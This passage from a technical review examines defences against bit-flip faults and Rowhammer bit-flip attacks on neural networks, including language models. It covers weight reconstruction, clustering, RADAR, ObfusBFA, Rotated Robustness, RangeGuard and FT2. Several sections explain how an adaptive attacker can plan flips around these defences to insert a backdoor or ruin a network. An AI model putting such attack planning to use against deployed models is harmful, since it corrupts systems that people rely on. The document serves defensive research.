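| Weight reconstruction | On the protected network | 94.04% | 89.51% |
| Weight clustering | On the protected network | 43.42% | 89.66% |

The network's accuracy was 92.62 per cent before any attack. The paper's table gives 91.77 per cent after the attack on the unprotected network. The text gives 97.77 per cent, which must be an error because it is higher than the accuracy before the attack.

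Reconstruction cut the backdoor's success rate by almost two-thirds against the unaware attacker, but a third of the triggered images still received the wrong label. That is far more than the 7 to 9 per cent that Tol and colleagues measured for three older attacks after discarding the flips that the memory couldn't produce.

The adaptive attacker did slightly better than the attacker who faced no defence. The only visible benefit of reconstruction was that the attack became a little easier to notice, because it lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3.1 percentage points from the original, compared with 0.85 points without the defence. The paper doesn't report how many bits the adaptive attack flipped, so reconstruction may also have forced the attacker to flip more.

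The adaptive attack succeeded even though its restriction to one flip per page should have helped reconstruction. A page holds 4,096 8-bit weights, so a small group of adjacent weights would rarely contain more than one faulty weight, and the correct ones would dominate the group's average.

The results come from a single network on a small set of images, and the success rates in the table assume that every chosen bit flips. The researchers didn't report a Rowhammer attack on the protected network in real memory. They also didn't test an adaptive version of the Bit-Flip Attack, which reconstruction was designed to stop. Their results show that a backdoor attacker can get around the defence, but don't measure how much accuracy the defence would preserve against an adaptive attacker who only wants to make the network fail.

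Weight clustering resisted the same kind of search better, although Tol and colleagues list both defences as ineffective. At nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images, the backdoor worked less than half as often. The attacker could raise the backdoor's success rate to 98.49 per cent with the same 112 flips, but accuracy on ordinary images then dropped to 9.9 per cent, no better than guessing. Clustering therefore made a hidden backdoor much harder to insert but didn't prevent the attacker from ruining the network.

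### Why the attacker can plan for reconstruction

A fixed reconstruction rule R becomes part of the network, so the protected network computes f(x, R(θ)) instead of f(x, θ). An attacker who knows R can replace θ + Δθ with R(θ + Δθ) in the loss and run the same search, which then scores each flip by its effect after reconstruction. The attacker can add the memory's limit of one flip per page to the search in much the same way.

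In the example group with a stored mean, flipping the top bit of the first weight changes it by −9 steps after reconstruction, from 6 to −3, instead of by −128. Flipping the next bit changes it by +3 steps instead of +64. A backdoor depends on many changes working together, and an attacker unaware of the reconstruction plans with the wrong size for nearly all of them. An adaptive attacker knows the real sizes and can choose flips whose smaller effects add up.

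Clipping and rounding make the search harder because their gradients are often zero, as with the hard cut-off that FitAct had to replace. The attacker can calculate gradients as if both operations left the weight unchanged, then run the real reconstruction to check whether a flip works. Programmers use the same method to train quantised networks. Tol and colleagues don't explain how their search handled these operations.

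A defence that limits what the attacker can do is harder to plan around than one that changes the result in a predictable way. Tol and colleagues found that a ResNet32 with weights restricted to two values occupied only 65 memory pages. At one flip per page, the attacker had at most 65 flips, too few to insert the backdoor. However, such networks are less accurate, and the protection depends on the memory. The researchers warn that other ways of causing faults may not be limited to one flip per page.

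### Adding detection

Five of the seven developers of weight reconstruction later presented *RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021), which checks for altered weights while the network is running and then tries to recover the lost accuracy. It divides the weights into groups and stores a checksum of the top bits in each group. At every inference, it recalculates the checksums and compares them with the stored ones.

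Tol and colleagues point out that their attacker could avoid this check by not flipping the top bits, but they didn't test this. Flipping the next bit changes a weight only half as much, so the attacker would probably need more flips. Checksums that cover all eight bits would catch these flips too, but the researchers estimate that such checksums could increase a ResNet20's running time by up to 40.11 per cent.

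### Keeping part of the defence secret

A secret grouping would make reconstruction harder to predict, because the attacker couldn't calculate a group's mean without knowing which weights are in it. But the attacker could test each set of flips on many random groupings and keep a set that works with most of them. Secrecy would also help less with large groups, since random groups of 64 weights from the same layer tend to have similar means.

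The more recent *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang) hides where the weights are stored. It adds random dummy layers and neurons that move the real weights to different places in memory without changing the network's outputs. The paper assumes that the attacker knows the original weights and how the defence works, but not the random numbers it uses.

A dummy neuron has all its weights and its bias set to zero, so it outputs 0 and adds nothing to the next layer. If each neuron in a layer has 64 weights of 8 bits each, adding a dummy neuron at the start of the layer moves all the later weights in that layer by 64 bytes. A flip aimed at the weight in byte 1,000 then hits the weight that used to be in byte 936, which is probably far less sensitive, so the targeted flip becomes almost random.

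Yan and colleagues report that their method preserved accuracy and made attacks much less successful, including when an adaptive attacker was allowed more flips. The method doesn't change the predictions of the undamaged network and needs no retraining. They class weight reconstruction as a defence that requires significant changes to a network, which can be difficult to make once the network is in use.

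An attacker who discovers the new layout could plan the flips again. Yan and colleagues therefore suggest replacing the layout regularly, for example every ten minutes, because Rowhammer attacks can take several hours. But once the attacker has found the weak cells and placed the weights there, 95 flips take only about 38 seconds at the 0.4 seconds per row that Tol and colleagues measured. The protection therefore depends mainly on how long the layout stays secret.

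That secrecy isn't guaranteed on a shared machine. *Exploration of Security and Privacy Challenges through Adversarial Weight Perturbation* (Rakin, 2022) describes a way to steal some of a network's weight bits indirectly, through a side channel in memory. Rakin used the stolen bits to build a copy of the network. A similar leak might reveal a secret grouping or layout, although changing it often would leave the attacker less time to use it.

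*DNN-Defender* also makes chosen flips behave more like random ones, but by swapping data inside the memory chip. According to the paper, this reduces a targeted Rowhammer attack to the level of a random one. Such a defence doesn't depend on how the network calculates its weights, but it needs support from the memory hardware.

Reconstruction also doesn't protect the program's instructions. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that defences built for networks running in a machine learning framework can't protect compiled ones. An attacker could flip a bit in the instructions that rebuild the weights, just as they could in the instructions that check activations. *ObfusBFA* also covers this case, by adding dummy operations that move the program's instructions to new addresses.

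## Language models: RangeGuard and Rotated Robustness

A single bound per layer works poorly in many language models because a few of their activations are normally very large. A language model represents each token, which is a word or piece of a word, as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each position in the vector is a channel. Most channels stay close to zero, but a few regularly reach values many times larger. A bound high enough to leave these outliers unchanged is far too high for the other channels.

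Sun and colleagues found such outliers in Vicuna-7B, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters. Most values in one of its layers were close to 0, but a few were so large that the chart's scale ran into the thousands. Suppose the largest correct value in such a layer is 4,000, and the layer uses 16-bit floats with five exponent bits. Flipping the top exponent bit of a small number multiplies it by 2^16, or 65,536, so 0.05 becomes 3,277. A bound of 4,000 would miss this error, while a bound of 45, the highest that Geissler and colleagues recorded in ResNet-50, would catch it.

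Rotated Robustness spreads outliers over many channels. RangeGuard instead compares each value with the range it belonged to when it was written to memory.

### Why one channel makes a weight dangerous

In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters. They measured perplexity, or how uncertain the model is about the next token. A perplexity of 25 is equivalent to choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. At a fault rate of 3 × 10^−4, most of the 500 runs stayed close to the normal perplexity, but 26 exceeded 100, which Liu and Chen count as a failure. The worst reached 6,442.

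They then traced some of these failures to single flips that could each ruin the model. The flips they traced all hit weights that multiply channel 706. This channel reaches about 6, while the channels around it mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2.

If a flip changes a weight by ΔW and the input to that weight is x, the layer's output changes by

Δy = x × ΔW

Suppose a bit flip changes a weight by 0.5. The output error is 0.1 if the channel's value is 0.2, but 3 if the value is 6. A bound on weights can't distinguish the two cases, because the faulty weight is the same in both and may lie within its normal range. A bound on the layer's outputs would catch the larger error only if the error pushed an output past its usual maximum.

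Liu and Chen found similar flips in two larger models. The table gives the highest value that each affected channel reached on sample text:

| Model | Highest value in the channel | Rank among the layer's channels | Perplexity before the flip | Perplexity after one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 7.81 | 2nd of 768 | 25.17 | 2,480 |
| Llama-2-7B | 9.44 | 1st of 4,096 | 5.18 | 21,800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 141 | 1st of 3,584 | 6.13 | 428,000 |

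Three hand-checked flips are too few to show that outlier channels cause most failures, but it is unlikely that all three hit such high-ranking channels by chance.

### Rotating activations and weights together

Rotated Robustness multiplies a layer's activations X by a matrix Q and its weights W by the transpose of Q. The matrix is orthogonal, which means that Q times its transpose is the identity matrix. The two changes therefore cancel out:

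XW = X(QQᵀ)W = (XQ)(QᵀW)

With two channels, the method replaces the values a and b with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. Here is an example with activations of 6 and 0.2:

| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 6 and 0.2 | 4.38 and 4.10 |
| Weights | 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.283 and −0.141 |
| Output | 0.60 + 0.06 = 0.66 | 1.24 − 0.58 = 0.66 |
| Output error if the first weight is wrong by 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.19 |
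| Output error if the second weight is wrong by 0.5 | 0.10 | 2.05 |

With only two channels, the rotation is a poor trade-off because it reduces the largest possible error but makes an error in the other weight more harmful. The benefit grows when the method mixes more channels, because a value x spread over n channels adds only x/√n to each. Spread over 512 channels, channel 706's peak of 6 adds only about 0.27 to each. With a weight error of 0.5, the peak then contributes about 0.13 to the output error instead of 3.

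The method mixes many channels by repeating the two-channel step. One round spreads a value x over two channels, two rounds over four, and nine rounds over 512. After d rounds, each channel receives x/2^(d/2).

The largest activation doesn't always shrink, because contributions from several channels can add up. For example, activations of 6 and 6 become 8.49 and 0. Liu and Chen therefore guarantee only that each channel's own contribution shrinks.

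Rotated Robustness sets how much to mix each channel based on the largest activation recorded in that channel when the models ran on 128 sample texts of 2,048 tokens. The most extreme channels get the maximum number of mixing rounds. A channel counts as extreme if its peak is above 1, more than twice the layer's average peak, and more than six standard deviations above that average. Channels with lower peaks may get fewer rounds, which saves computing time.

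Choosing the right channels matters a great deal. When Liu and Chen assigned the channels at random but kept the total amount of mixing the same, the perplexity of Llama-2-7B after 100 chosen flips was 181,000, compared with 5.31 with the normal method.

The weights are rotated once, before deployment, but the activations must be rotated during every inference. The device stores the rotated weights as 8-bit integers, and rounding affects them differently from the original weights, so in practice the output only approximately matches that of the unrotated model.

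### Random and chosen flips

Liu and Chen tested four models against random bit flips, with 1,000 runs per model at a fault rate of 3 × 10^−4. At that rate, each 7-billion-parameter model had more than 15 million flipped bits per run.

| Model | Failures without protection | Worst perplexity without protection | Worst perplexity with Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.2% | 226 | 15.52 |
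| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.1% | 153 | 12.23 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1% | 934 | 6.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | 32,500 | 8.43 |

No protected run failed, but with 1,000 runs per model, each model's true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. RADAR, the checksum method, failed in every run because it suppresses faulty groups of weights instead of repairing them, and this test produced too many faulty groups.

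They then attacked eight models with the step-by-step search of the Bit-Flip Attack. The search used the rotated weights and their gradients, so it planned for the weights that the device actually stored. Without protection, all eight models exceeded a perplexity of 100 after between 2 and 18 flips. The table compares Rotated Robustness with QuaRot, an earlier rotation method designed to improve quantisation:

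| Model | Flips needed with QuaRot | Flips needed with Rotated Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 40 | 79 |
| SmolLM2-360M | 43 | More than 100 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 80 | 99 |
| Five larger models | More than 100 | More than 100 |

QuaRot also had no failures under random flips, so rotation itself seems to provide most of the protection in larger models, while the more careful choice of channels mainly helps small ones. The search stopped at 100 flips, so the results don't show how many the larger models can withstand. Tol and colleagues planned a Rowhammer backdoor that used 95 flips, so an attack of that size is conceivable.

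In another test, the attacker knew the rotation and tried to recreate the three single-flip failures. One wrong weight in the original model corresponds to small changes in hundreds or thousands of rotated weights, so recreating the failures took 1,906 flips in OPT-125M, 6,133 in Qwen2.5-7B and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B. With RADAR, two flips were enough in each case.

A successful attack can take far fewer flips than these, because an attacker doesn't need to reproduce one particular error. The step-by-step search ruined OPT-125M with 79 flips, about a twenty-fourth of the 1,906. Liu and Chen also say their figures are not a lower limit for all possible attacks.

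All the tests flipped only the 8-bit weights of linear layers. The method doesn't protect scale factors, token embeddings (the vectors that first represent each token) or the weights in normalisation layers. The tests also left out the data that describes the rotation. A flip there could send an activation to the wrong place, so a device would need to protect that data separately.

### What the rotation costs

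The rotation seems to have little effect on a fault-free model. With Rotated Robustness, Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 5.20 after 30 chosen flips, compared with 5.18 for the original model without flips. After 100 flips, Qwen2.5-7B scored 71.5 per cent on questions from four subject areas, 72 per cent on HellaSwag and 84 per cent on PIQA. The last two are tests of everyday reasoning. Liu and Chen describe these scores as close to those without faults, but they used only 100 questions from each reasoning test, so differences of several points could be due to chance.

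They measured the cost on an NVIDIA H200 processor with eight texts at a time. A language model first processes the whole prompt, and then it generates the answer one token at a time, so the table separates these two steps:

| Model | Extra storage | Extra time for the prompt | Extra time per generated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 0.584% | 14.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.202% | 9.4% | 0.5% |
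| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.104% | 6.1% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.097% | 5.2% | 4.1% |

Each input channel takes six extra bytes: four for its place in the order, one for the number of rounds and one for a sign. For a layer with 2,048 inputs and 2,048 outputs, this adds 12 kilobytes to 4 megabytes of weights. Smaller layers have fewer weights per channel, so their relative storage overhead is higher.

QuaRot increased prompt processing time by 13.9 to 68.2 per cent, so the newer method's main advantage in large models is speed. RADAR added less than 5 per cent to prompt processing time, but up to 130.8 per cent to the time for each generated token.

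### RangeGuard: a label for each value

Rotated Robustness makes faulty weights less harmful but leaves them in memory, while RangeGuard replaces faulty values as the processor reads them. Ko and colleagues designed RangeGuard to reuse the 2 bytes of check bits that graphics processors already set aside for every 32 bytes of data. It uses these bits to protect only the approximate size of each value, rather than to restore the data exactly.

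For a block of eight 32-bit numbers, it works as follows:

1. When the processor writes the block, RangeGuard gives each number a 4-bit label for the range it belongs to.
2. It calculates 2 bytes of check bits from the eight labels. It then discards the labels and stores the check bits with the full data.
3. When the processor reads the block, RangeGuard works out the labels again from the data, which may now contain errors.
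4. It uses the check bits to find and correct any labels that have changed.
5. If a label has changed, RangeGuard replaces the number with a fixed value from the correct range. Otherwise, it passes the number on as it is.

The ranges can be quite coarse. Ko and colleagues give an example for bfloat16 numbers with four ranges, which depend only on the exponent:

| Size of the number | Replacement |
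|---|---|
| Below 2 | 0.5 |
| 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 4 to 8 | 4 |
| 8 and above | 8 |

Applied to single bit flips, this example gives the following results:

| Correct number | After the flip | Result with RangeGuard |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 1.7 × 10^37 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Almost 0 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.7 × 10^20 | 1.7 × 10^20 |

RangeGuard doesn't correct the error in the first row because 0.05 and 0.8 are in the same range. Errors that stay within a range don't use up its correction capacity, however many there are. In the third row it repairs a number that has become too small, which an upper bound can't do.

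The last row shows that a number in the highest range can grow enormously without changing its label, because that range has no upper limit. Few weights are large enough to start there, but outlier activations often are. A separate upper bound on activations would catch the value 1.7 × 10^20, though Ko and colleagues didn't test this combination.

### How Ko and colleagues choose the ranges

RangeGuard sets the ranges to minimise the average difference between a correct number and its replacement. If the numbers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best four ranges have boundaries at −0.82σ, 0 and 0.82σ. The replacements are −1.27σ, −0.38σ, 0.38σ and 1.27σ.

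This could also help with 8-bit weights, where ordinary bounds fail. Suppose the weights have a standard deviation of 40 steps, and a flip in the top bit again turns 5 into −123. The label changes because 5 lies between 0 and 33, while −123 lies below −33. RangeGuard would replace the weight with 15, reducing the error from 128 steps to 10. This is an inference from the published ranges, since Ko and colleagues measured model accuracy only with bfloat16 numbers.

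For bfloat16, RangeGuard uses only the exponent to keep the hardware simple, so it doesn't detect a flipped sign. Its four-range example assumes a σ of 4, which covers most values in a language model. Much smaller or larger values of σ sharply reduced accuracy under faults. Separate ranges for each weight or activation matrix weren't needed at a fault rate of 10^−5 and would have required much more hardware.

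### Two errors per block

Ko and colleagues claim that RangeGuard can tolerate two out-of-range errors in a 32-byte block, even if the errors affect all 64 bits of two 32-bit numbers. The claim follows from the labels' Reed–Solomon code, which can correct half as many wrong symbols as it has check symbols. Its 2 bytes hold four 4-bit check symbols, so it can correct two wrong labels.

"Tolerate" here means that each faulty number ends up in its correct range, not that RangeGuard restores the original number. The code cannot correct three or more wrong labels. When faults corrupted the whole block, the code detected 99.998 per cent of cases, and the rest passed as silent errors.

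A second version uses 8-bit symbols. It corrects only one wrong label per block, but it can distinguish 16 ranges for each bfloat16 number instead of four, so the replacements are closer to the original values. Both versions of RangeGuard could handle a fault that affected a whole 32-bit region, while conventional protection, modelled on current graphics memory, could correct only 0.003 per cent of such faults.

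The disadvantage is that RangeGuard does not correct errors exactly and ignores even a single flipped bit if the number stays within its range. The operating system can therefore keep an ordinary error-correcting code for data that must be exact.

### Llama-3.2-1B under random faults

Unprotected language models can fail at very low fault rates. Ko and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B on multiple-choice science questions. They flipped only top exponent bits in weights and activations, averaging about 1.5 flips per test. In 10 of 100 tests, accuracy fell almost to the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

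They think language models are more fragile than image classifiers because attention and shortcut connections carry errors through the network. Size probably matters too, since each test of Llama-3.2-1B involved about 156 billion activations, and the same fault rate therefore produces far more flips than in a small classifier.

With a more realistic mixture of single flips and larger faults, the unprotected model's accuracy dropped sharply at a fault rate of around 10^−10. With RangeGuard, it stayed close to the fault-free level at 10^−6 (roughly 2.5 million wrong bits per test) and fell only slightly at 10^−5 (roughly 25 million). The larger Llama-3.1-8B stayed close to its fault-free accuracy only up to 10^−7. Ko and colleagues show the accuracies in charts and don't give exact figures.

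Most computers have far fewer errors. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives typical fault rates of 10^−12 to 10^−11 for server memory with error correction and 10^−6 to 10^−5 for hardware exposed to radiation.

RangeGuard takes up no extra memory, but it needs new circuits in the memory controller. The 8-bit version requires about 87,600 transistors, less than a millionth of the 208 billion in one of NVIDIA's Blackwell processors. A processor with many memory channels would need several copies, but a thousand copies would use about 0.04 per cent of its transistors. Each read takes one clock cycle longer. In simulations of an older NVIDIA processor, the extra cycle reduced speed by 0.008 per cent on average, although the test programs didn't include a language model.

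Ko and colleagues injected only random faults, so they didn't test whether RangeGuard withstands a bit-flip attack. An attacker who knows the ranges could choose flips that stay inside them, or enlarge activations that are already in the highest range. The attacker could also try to cause out-of-range errors in three of the eight regions of a block, which the codes would often detect but couldn't repair.

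### FT2: setting bounds while the model runs

RangeGuard can't correct errors in an arithmetic unit, because it calculates the label after the error has happened. FT2, by Sun and colleagues, covers these errors by limiting activations. It obtains its bounds while the model is generating an answer, so it needs no profiling in advance.

Profiling a language model can take a long time. Sun and colleagues needed between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on an NVIDIA A100 processor to profile various models on 20 per cent of the training data. Suitable data may also be unavailable, and bounds from other data can make a model less accurate. When they protected a question-answering model with bounds taken from tweets, translations, programming tasks and chatbot prompts, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09 to 1.81 per cent, even without any faults. These figures are rough because the test used only 50 questions.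 For comparison, single random flips normally cause failures in only 0.92 to 3.03 per cent of unprotected runs.

FT2 records the lowest and highest values in each protected layer while the model processes the prompt and generates the first token. It then doubles these values and uses them as bounds for all later tokens. If the values range from −3 to 5, for example, the bounds are −6 and 10. The later inputs contain the whole prompt as well as the new tokens, so their activations tend to be similar to the ones FT2 recorded.

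The limits have to be widened because one prompt doesn't show the full range of correct values. In a test on mathematics problems, Qwen2-7B failed more often with the original limits than with no protection. Raising the limits by a quarter greatly reduced failures, and raising them further made little difference.

FT2 saturates out-of-range values, as Ranger does, because language models produce outliers even without faults, and zeroing would erase any that exceed the bound. But doubling the limits loosens bounds that are already loose. In a layer whose values reach 4,000 during the first token, the bound becomes 8,000, and the faulty value of 3,277 from the earlier example still passes. FT2 works better where values stay small. In the layers of OPT-6.7B that it protects, most values lie between −1 and 1.

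Across seven models, FT2 reduced silent data corruption by 92.92 per cent on average and increased running time by 3.42 per cent. Sun and colleagues assumed that error-correcting codes protect the memory, so they injected faults only into calculations, with one fault per answer. They didn't test deliberate attacks.

### Is the first token safe?

FT2 has no bounds to apply while the model generates the first token, so it only replaces "not a number" values. Sun and colleagues consider this acceptable because generating the first token took less than 9 per cent of the running time in their tests, so a random fault would seldom occur then. They also argue that the first token is often an unimportant word such as "the". When they injected faults only at this stage, at most 0.41 per cent of the answers were wrong, even if the fault hit an exponent bit.

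However, their answers were 60 or 180 tokens long. In a multiple-choice test, the first token may be the entire answer. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) injected single bit flips into three language models and found that calculation errors did the most harm in such tests when they occurred while the model generated the first token. On a set of yes-or-no questions, these errors reduced average accuracy from 83.71 to 79.47 per cent. Errors during later tokens made no difference, because the model had already answered.

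FT2 would therefore give little protection to a system that answers in one token. Huang and colleagues suggest generating the first token twice and comparing the results. This would fit well with FT2, but it would almost double the computation for very short answers.

They also found that the most sensitive layer is the one that compresses each token's vector after the feed-forward part has expanded it. FT2 gives this layer its own bound. The layers that expand the vector were the most resistant, perhaps because the error is spread over more numbers. Faults in the last three or four blocks did more harm than faults in earlier blocks, since fewer layers remained to correct them.

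### How faults appear in the text

A bit flip can make a language model produce text that is fluent but wrong. Wen and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights of models that solve competition mathematics problems or write computer programs. They sorted the faulty answers into four kinds:

- **Logical errors:** the text reads normally, but the reasoning contradicts itself, contains a false step or goes round in circles.
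- **Language drift:** the answer is grammatical but mixes languages, such as English and Chinese.
- **Early stopping:** the answer ends before the reasoning is complete.
- **Nonsense:** the answer consists of repeated or malformed tokens.

In mathematics, logical errors were the most common kind at the lowest fault rates. Language drift and early stopping appeared as the rate rose, and nonsense dominated at the highest rates. Errors at the lowest fault rates can therefore be the hardest for a reader to notice.

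The errors of the programming models changed more abruptly as the fault rate rose. Up to a rate of 10^−9, most of their faulty answers contained logical errors, but at higher rates all of these answers were nonsense. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the strict rules of programming languages, but they used different models for the two tasks, so the models themselves may explain part of the difference.

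Huang and colleagues saw a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese, the two main languages in its training data, after a single bit flip. They also found that in long answers, faulty weights did more harm than brief calculation errors, because the same wrong weight affects every token. On a programming test, average accuracy fell from 42.43 to 38.23 per cent when a weight was faulty from the start of the prompt, and to 40.18 per cent after a single calculation error at that stage.

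## Choosing the threshold, and what it costs in accuracy and latency

A designer who limits activations has to choose a threshold and a replacement for values beyond it. Both choices can reduce accuracy even without faults, because correct values sometimes cross the threshold. Checking activations against the threshold also takes a little time on every input.

### Observed maximum or percentile

By default, Ranger sets each threshold to the highest activation it recorded during profiling, so none of the profiled values exceeds it. A percentile gives a lower threshold. The 99.9th percentile, for example, is the level that 99.9 per cent of the profiled activations don't exceed. In a layer that computes 100,000 activations per input, the number above it averages

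100,000 × 0.001 = 100

The threshold therefore alters about 100 correct activations in that layer at every inference, or about 1,000 if it is set at the 99th percentile. The altered activations are the largest in the layer. If ReLU has set half of the layer to 0, the 100 altered values make up 0.2 per cent of the nonzero activations.

In return, a lower threshold limits the damage from faults more tightly. *Reliable Remote Inference from Unreliable Components* (2026) gives a bound on the worst case. If X is the correct value and a limit keeps the faulty value X̂ between −A and A, then

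(X − X̂)² ≤ (|X| + A)² ≤ 2X² + 2A²

The last term grows with the square of the limit, so halving A reduces that term to a quarter.

How much a lower threshold helps depends on the number format. Geissler and colleagues flipped single random bits in 32-bit floating-point weights and activations. Between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the flips that changed the network's answer pushed at least one activation past its observed maximum, so a lower threshold could detect few additional harmful flips. It could help more in the fixed-point format used in the FitAct tests, where many flips cause moderate errors.

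### The steering test

Chen and colleagues tried lower thresholds on the version of the Dave steering network that outputs degrees. They measured its fault-free accuracy by average deviation, which is the mean error per frame, and by root mean square error (RMSE), which gives large errors more weight because it squares errors before averaging them.

| Threshold | RMSE | Average deviation |
|---|---|---|
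| None | 6.07 | 2.65 |
| Observed maximum | 6.07 | 2.65 |
| 99.9th percentile | 8.57 | 2.88 |
| 99th percentile | 12.37 | 4.08 |
| 98th percentile | 13.94 | 4.88 |

Lowering the threshold from the maximum to the 99.9th percentile cut the share of faults that caused errors above 120 degrees from 2.23 to 0.27 per cent. It also raised the average deviation by 9 per cent and the RMSE by 41 per cent. Chen and colleagues call the loss of accuracy marginal, which is a fair description only of the rise in average deviation.

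A 41 per cent rise in RMSE means the mean squared error doubled, from about 37 to 73. The average deviation hardly changed, so much of the additional error probably came from a few frames with very large mistakes. For example, if 3 frames in 2,000 went from almost correct to wrong by 158 degrees, the RMSE and the average deviation would both change by roughly the reported amounts. Other patterns are possible, but the lower threshold may itself cause some of the extreme steering errors it is supposed to prevent.

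The strongest activations seem to matter most. Limiting the top 0.1 per cent raised the RMSE by 2.5, while also limiting the next 0.9 per cent, nine times as many activations, raised it by only another 3.8.

### When a lower threshold is worth it

A lower threshold can cause errors on any input, but it prevents them only when a fault is present. Let q be the share of inputs that the network processes with a fault present. Let G be the reduction in the failure rate on those inputs, and L the increase in the failure rate on all the others. The lower threshold reduces the total number of failures if

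q × G > (1 − q) × L

In the steering test, G is 2.23 − 0.27, or 1.96 percentage points. If L were 0.15 points, as in the example of 3 frames in 2,000, the lower threshold would give a net benefit only if more than 7 per cent of frames had a fault.

Brief calculation errors are far rarer than that, but a corrupted weight affects every input until the device reloads it, and memory running at very low voltage may always contain some wrong bits. This helps explain why FT-ClipAct and FitAct, which protect against faults in stored weights, lower their thresholds below the observed maximum, while Ranger does not by default.

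### Inputs unlike the profiling data

A threshold set to the highest activation observed in profiling is reliable only for inputs similar to those profiled. If a designer profiles n images and then runs the network on a new one from the same source, each of the n + 1 images is equally likely to produce the highest activation in a given layer. The new image therefore has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding that layer's threshold.

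Chen and colleagues profiled 186,056 images for VGG16, which has 13 activation layers in their count. For 50,000 new images, the expected number of crossings is therefore

13 × 50,000 / 186,057 ≈ 3.5

They found 5, about as many as chance alone would produce with similar images. The result doesn't show how often a car's network would exceed its bounds in fog or with a different camera.

Bounds can also change when a network is retrained for another task. In ResNet-50, the highest activation per layer ranged across layers from 1 to 45 on ImageNet, but only from 1 to 19 after Geissler and colleagues retrained the network on images from traffic cameras. The old bounds would have been too loose for at least some layers, so a designer needs to profile the network again after retraining. Geissler and colleagues warn that any safety argument based on the bounds depends on the dataset.

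The same arithmetic suggests why FT2 needs a margin. If a prompt contains 100 tokens and the model then processes 59 more with similar activations, there is a 59 in 159 chance, or 37 per cent, that the highest value in a layer occurs after FT2 has set the bound. Without a margin, the bounds would therefore often alter correct values. Sun and colleagues took the idea of widening the bounds from MaxiMals, an earlier method for vision transformers.

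A margin lets through more correct values but also larger errors. Saturating is safer than zeroing when inputs may be unfamiliar, because a correct activation that exceeds the bound loses only the excess.

### Zeroing or saturating

Chen and colleagues rejected zeroing after it produced wrong answers for three of five inputs to VGG16. These were apparently the five inputs, out of 50,000, whose fault-free values had exceeded a bound. If so, zeroing affected only 3 answers in 50,000, or 0.006 per cent. Chen and colleagues also argue that zeros can produce more zeros in later multiplications. When Ranger saturated out-of-bound values, SqueezeNet classified about two more images in 50,000 correctly, because Ranger had reduced a large value that favoured a wrong label.

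The tests in *FitAct*, where Ranger gave almost no protection against faulty weights, support zeroing instead.

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different kinds of mistake. Take a bound of 45:

| Value found | Correct value | Error after zeroing | Error after saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^37, because of a fault | 3 | 3 | 42 |
| 46, without a fault | 46 | 46 | 1 |

When a faulty value exceeds the bound, zeroing gives a smaller error than saturating if the correct value is less than half the bound, as most activations are. When a correct value is just above the bound, saturating gives a much smaller error. If harm were proportional to the size of the error, zeroing would be better in this example when more than 54 per cent of the out-of-range values were faulty. The objection to zeroing came from its effect on correct values when there were no faults, while the FitAct results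 came from networks with hundreds of faulty weights.

### Weight faults and activation faults in the same networks

Geissler and colleagues compared both rules more directly, on the same networks and with both kinds of fault. They used ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet with 1,000 ImageNet images, and flipped one or ten sign or exponent bits at a time. For weights, they tried 500 sets of faults and ran all the images with each set. For activations, they injected new faults for every image, which gave 100,000 sets.

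With faulty weights, zeroing cut the SDC rate more than fiftyfold, to about 1 per cent or less, in all three networks. Saturating was much less effective, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet. With faulty activations, zeroing kept the SDC rate below 0.5 per cent, and saturating was also very effective except in AlexNet.

The type of fault therefore explains much of why saturating did well in the Ranger tests but badly in the FitAct tests, where it could fill whole feature maps with the layer's maximum.

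However, zeroing was at least as good as saturating for both kinds of fault, so the type of fault doesn't explain why Chen and colleagues rejected zeroing. Geissler and colleagues could not test Chen's objection, because no fault-free activation crossed a bound in their experiment. This is unsurprising, since they took the bounds from about 143,000 images and tested on only 1,000. For the roughly 50 activation layers of ResNet-50, we would expect about 0.3 crossings by chance.

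### Three other replacements

Geissler and colleagues also designed three replacement rules that try to restore more of the original feature map. The most successful, Backflip, uses the size of a faulty value to guess which bit flipped. With a bound of 45, it works as follows:

| Value found | Replacement |
|---|---|
| Above 45 × 2^64, or about 8 × 10^20 | 0 |
| Between 90 and 45 × 2^64 | 2 |
| Between 45 and 90 | 45 |

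The correct activation should have been below 45. A flip in the second-highest exponent bit can multiply it by at most 2^64, so any value above 45 × 2^64 must come from a flip in the top exponent bit. That bit is 0 only in numbers below 2, so the original was below 2, and Backflip cautiously replaces the value with 0. A value between 90 and 45 × 2^64 could have come from a flip in any of several bits, and Backflip replaces it with 2, a low estimate. If the value is between 45 and 90, the original was probably already close to the bound.

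Backflip protected the networks about as well as zeroing against both kinds of fault. It should also do less harm to correct activations that slightly exceed a bound, because it lowers them to the bound instead of setting them to 0. With a bound of 45, a correct value of 46 would become 45, while a faulty value of 10^37 would become 0. This would answer the main objection to zeroing, but the test by Geissler and colleagues included no correct activations just above a bound.

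Another rule, FmapRescale, shrinks the values above the upper bound in a feature map so that the largest equals the bound and the others keep some of their differences. If only one value is out of range, FmapRescale sets it to the bound, as saturating does. FmapRescale did better than saturating against faulty weights, which usually affect many values, but worse than the other rules against faulty activations.

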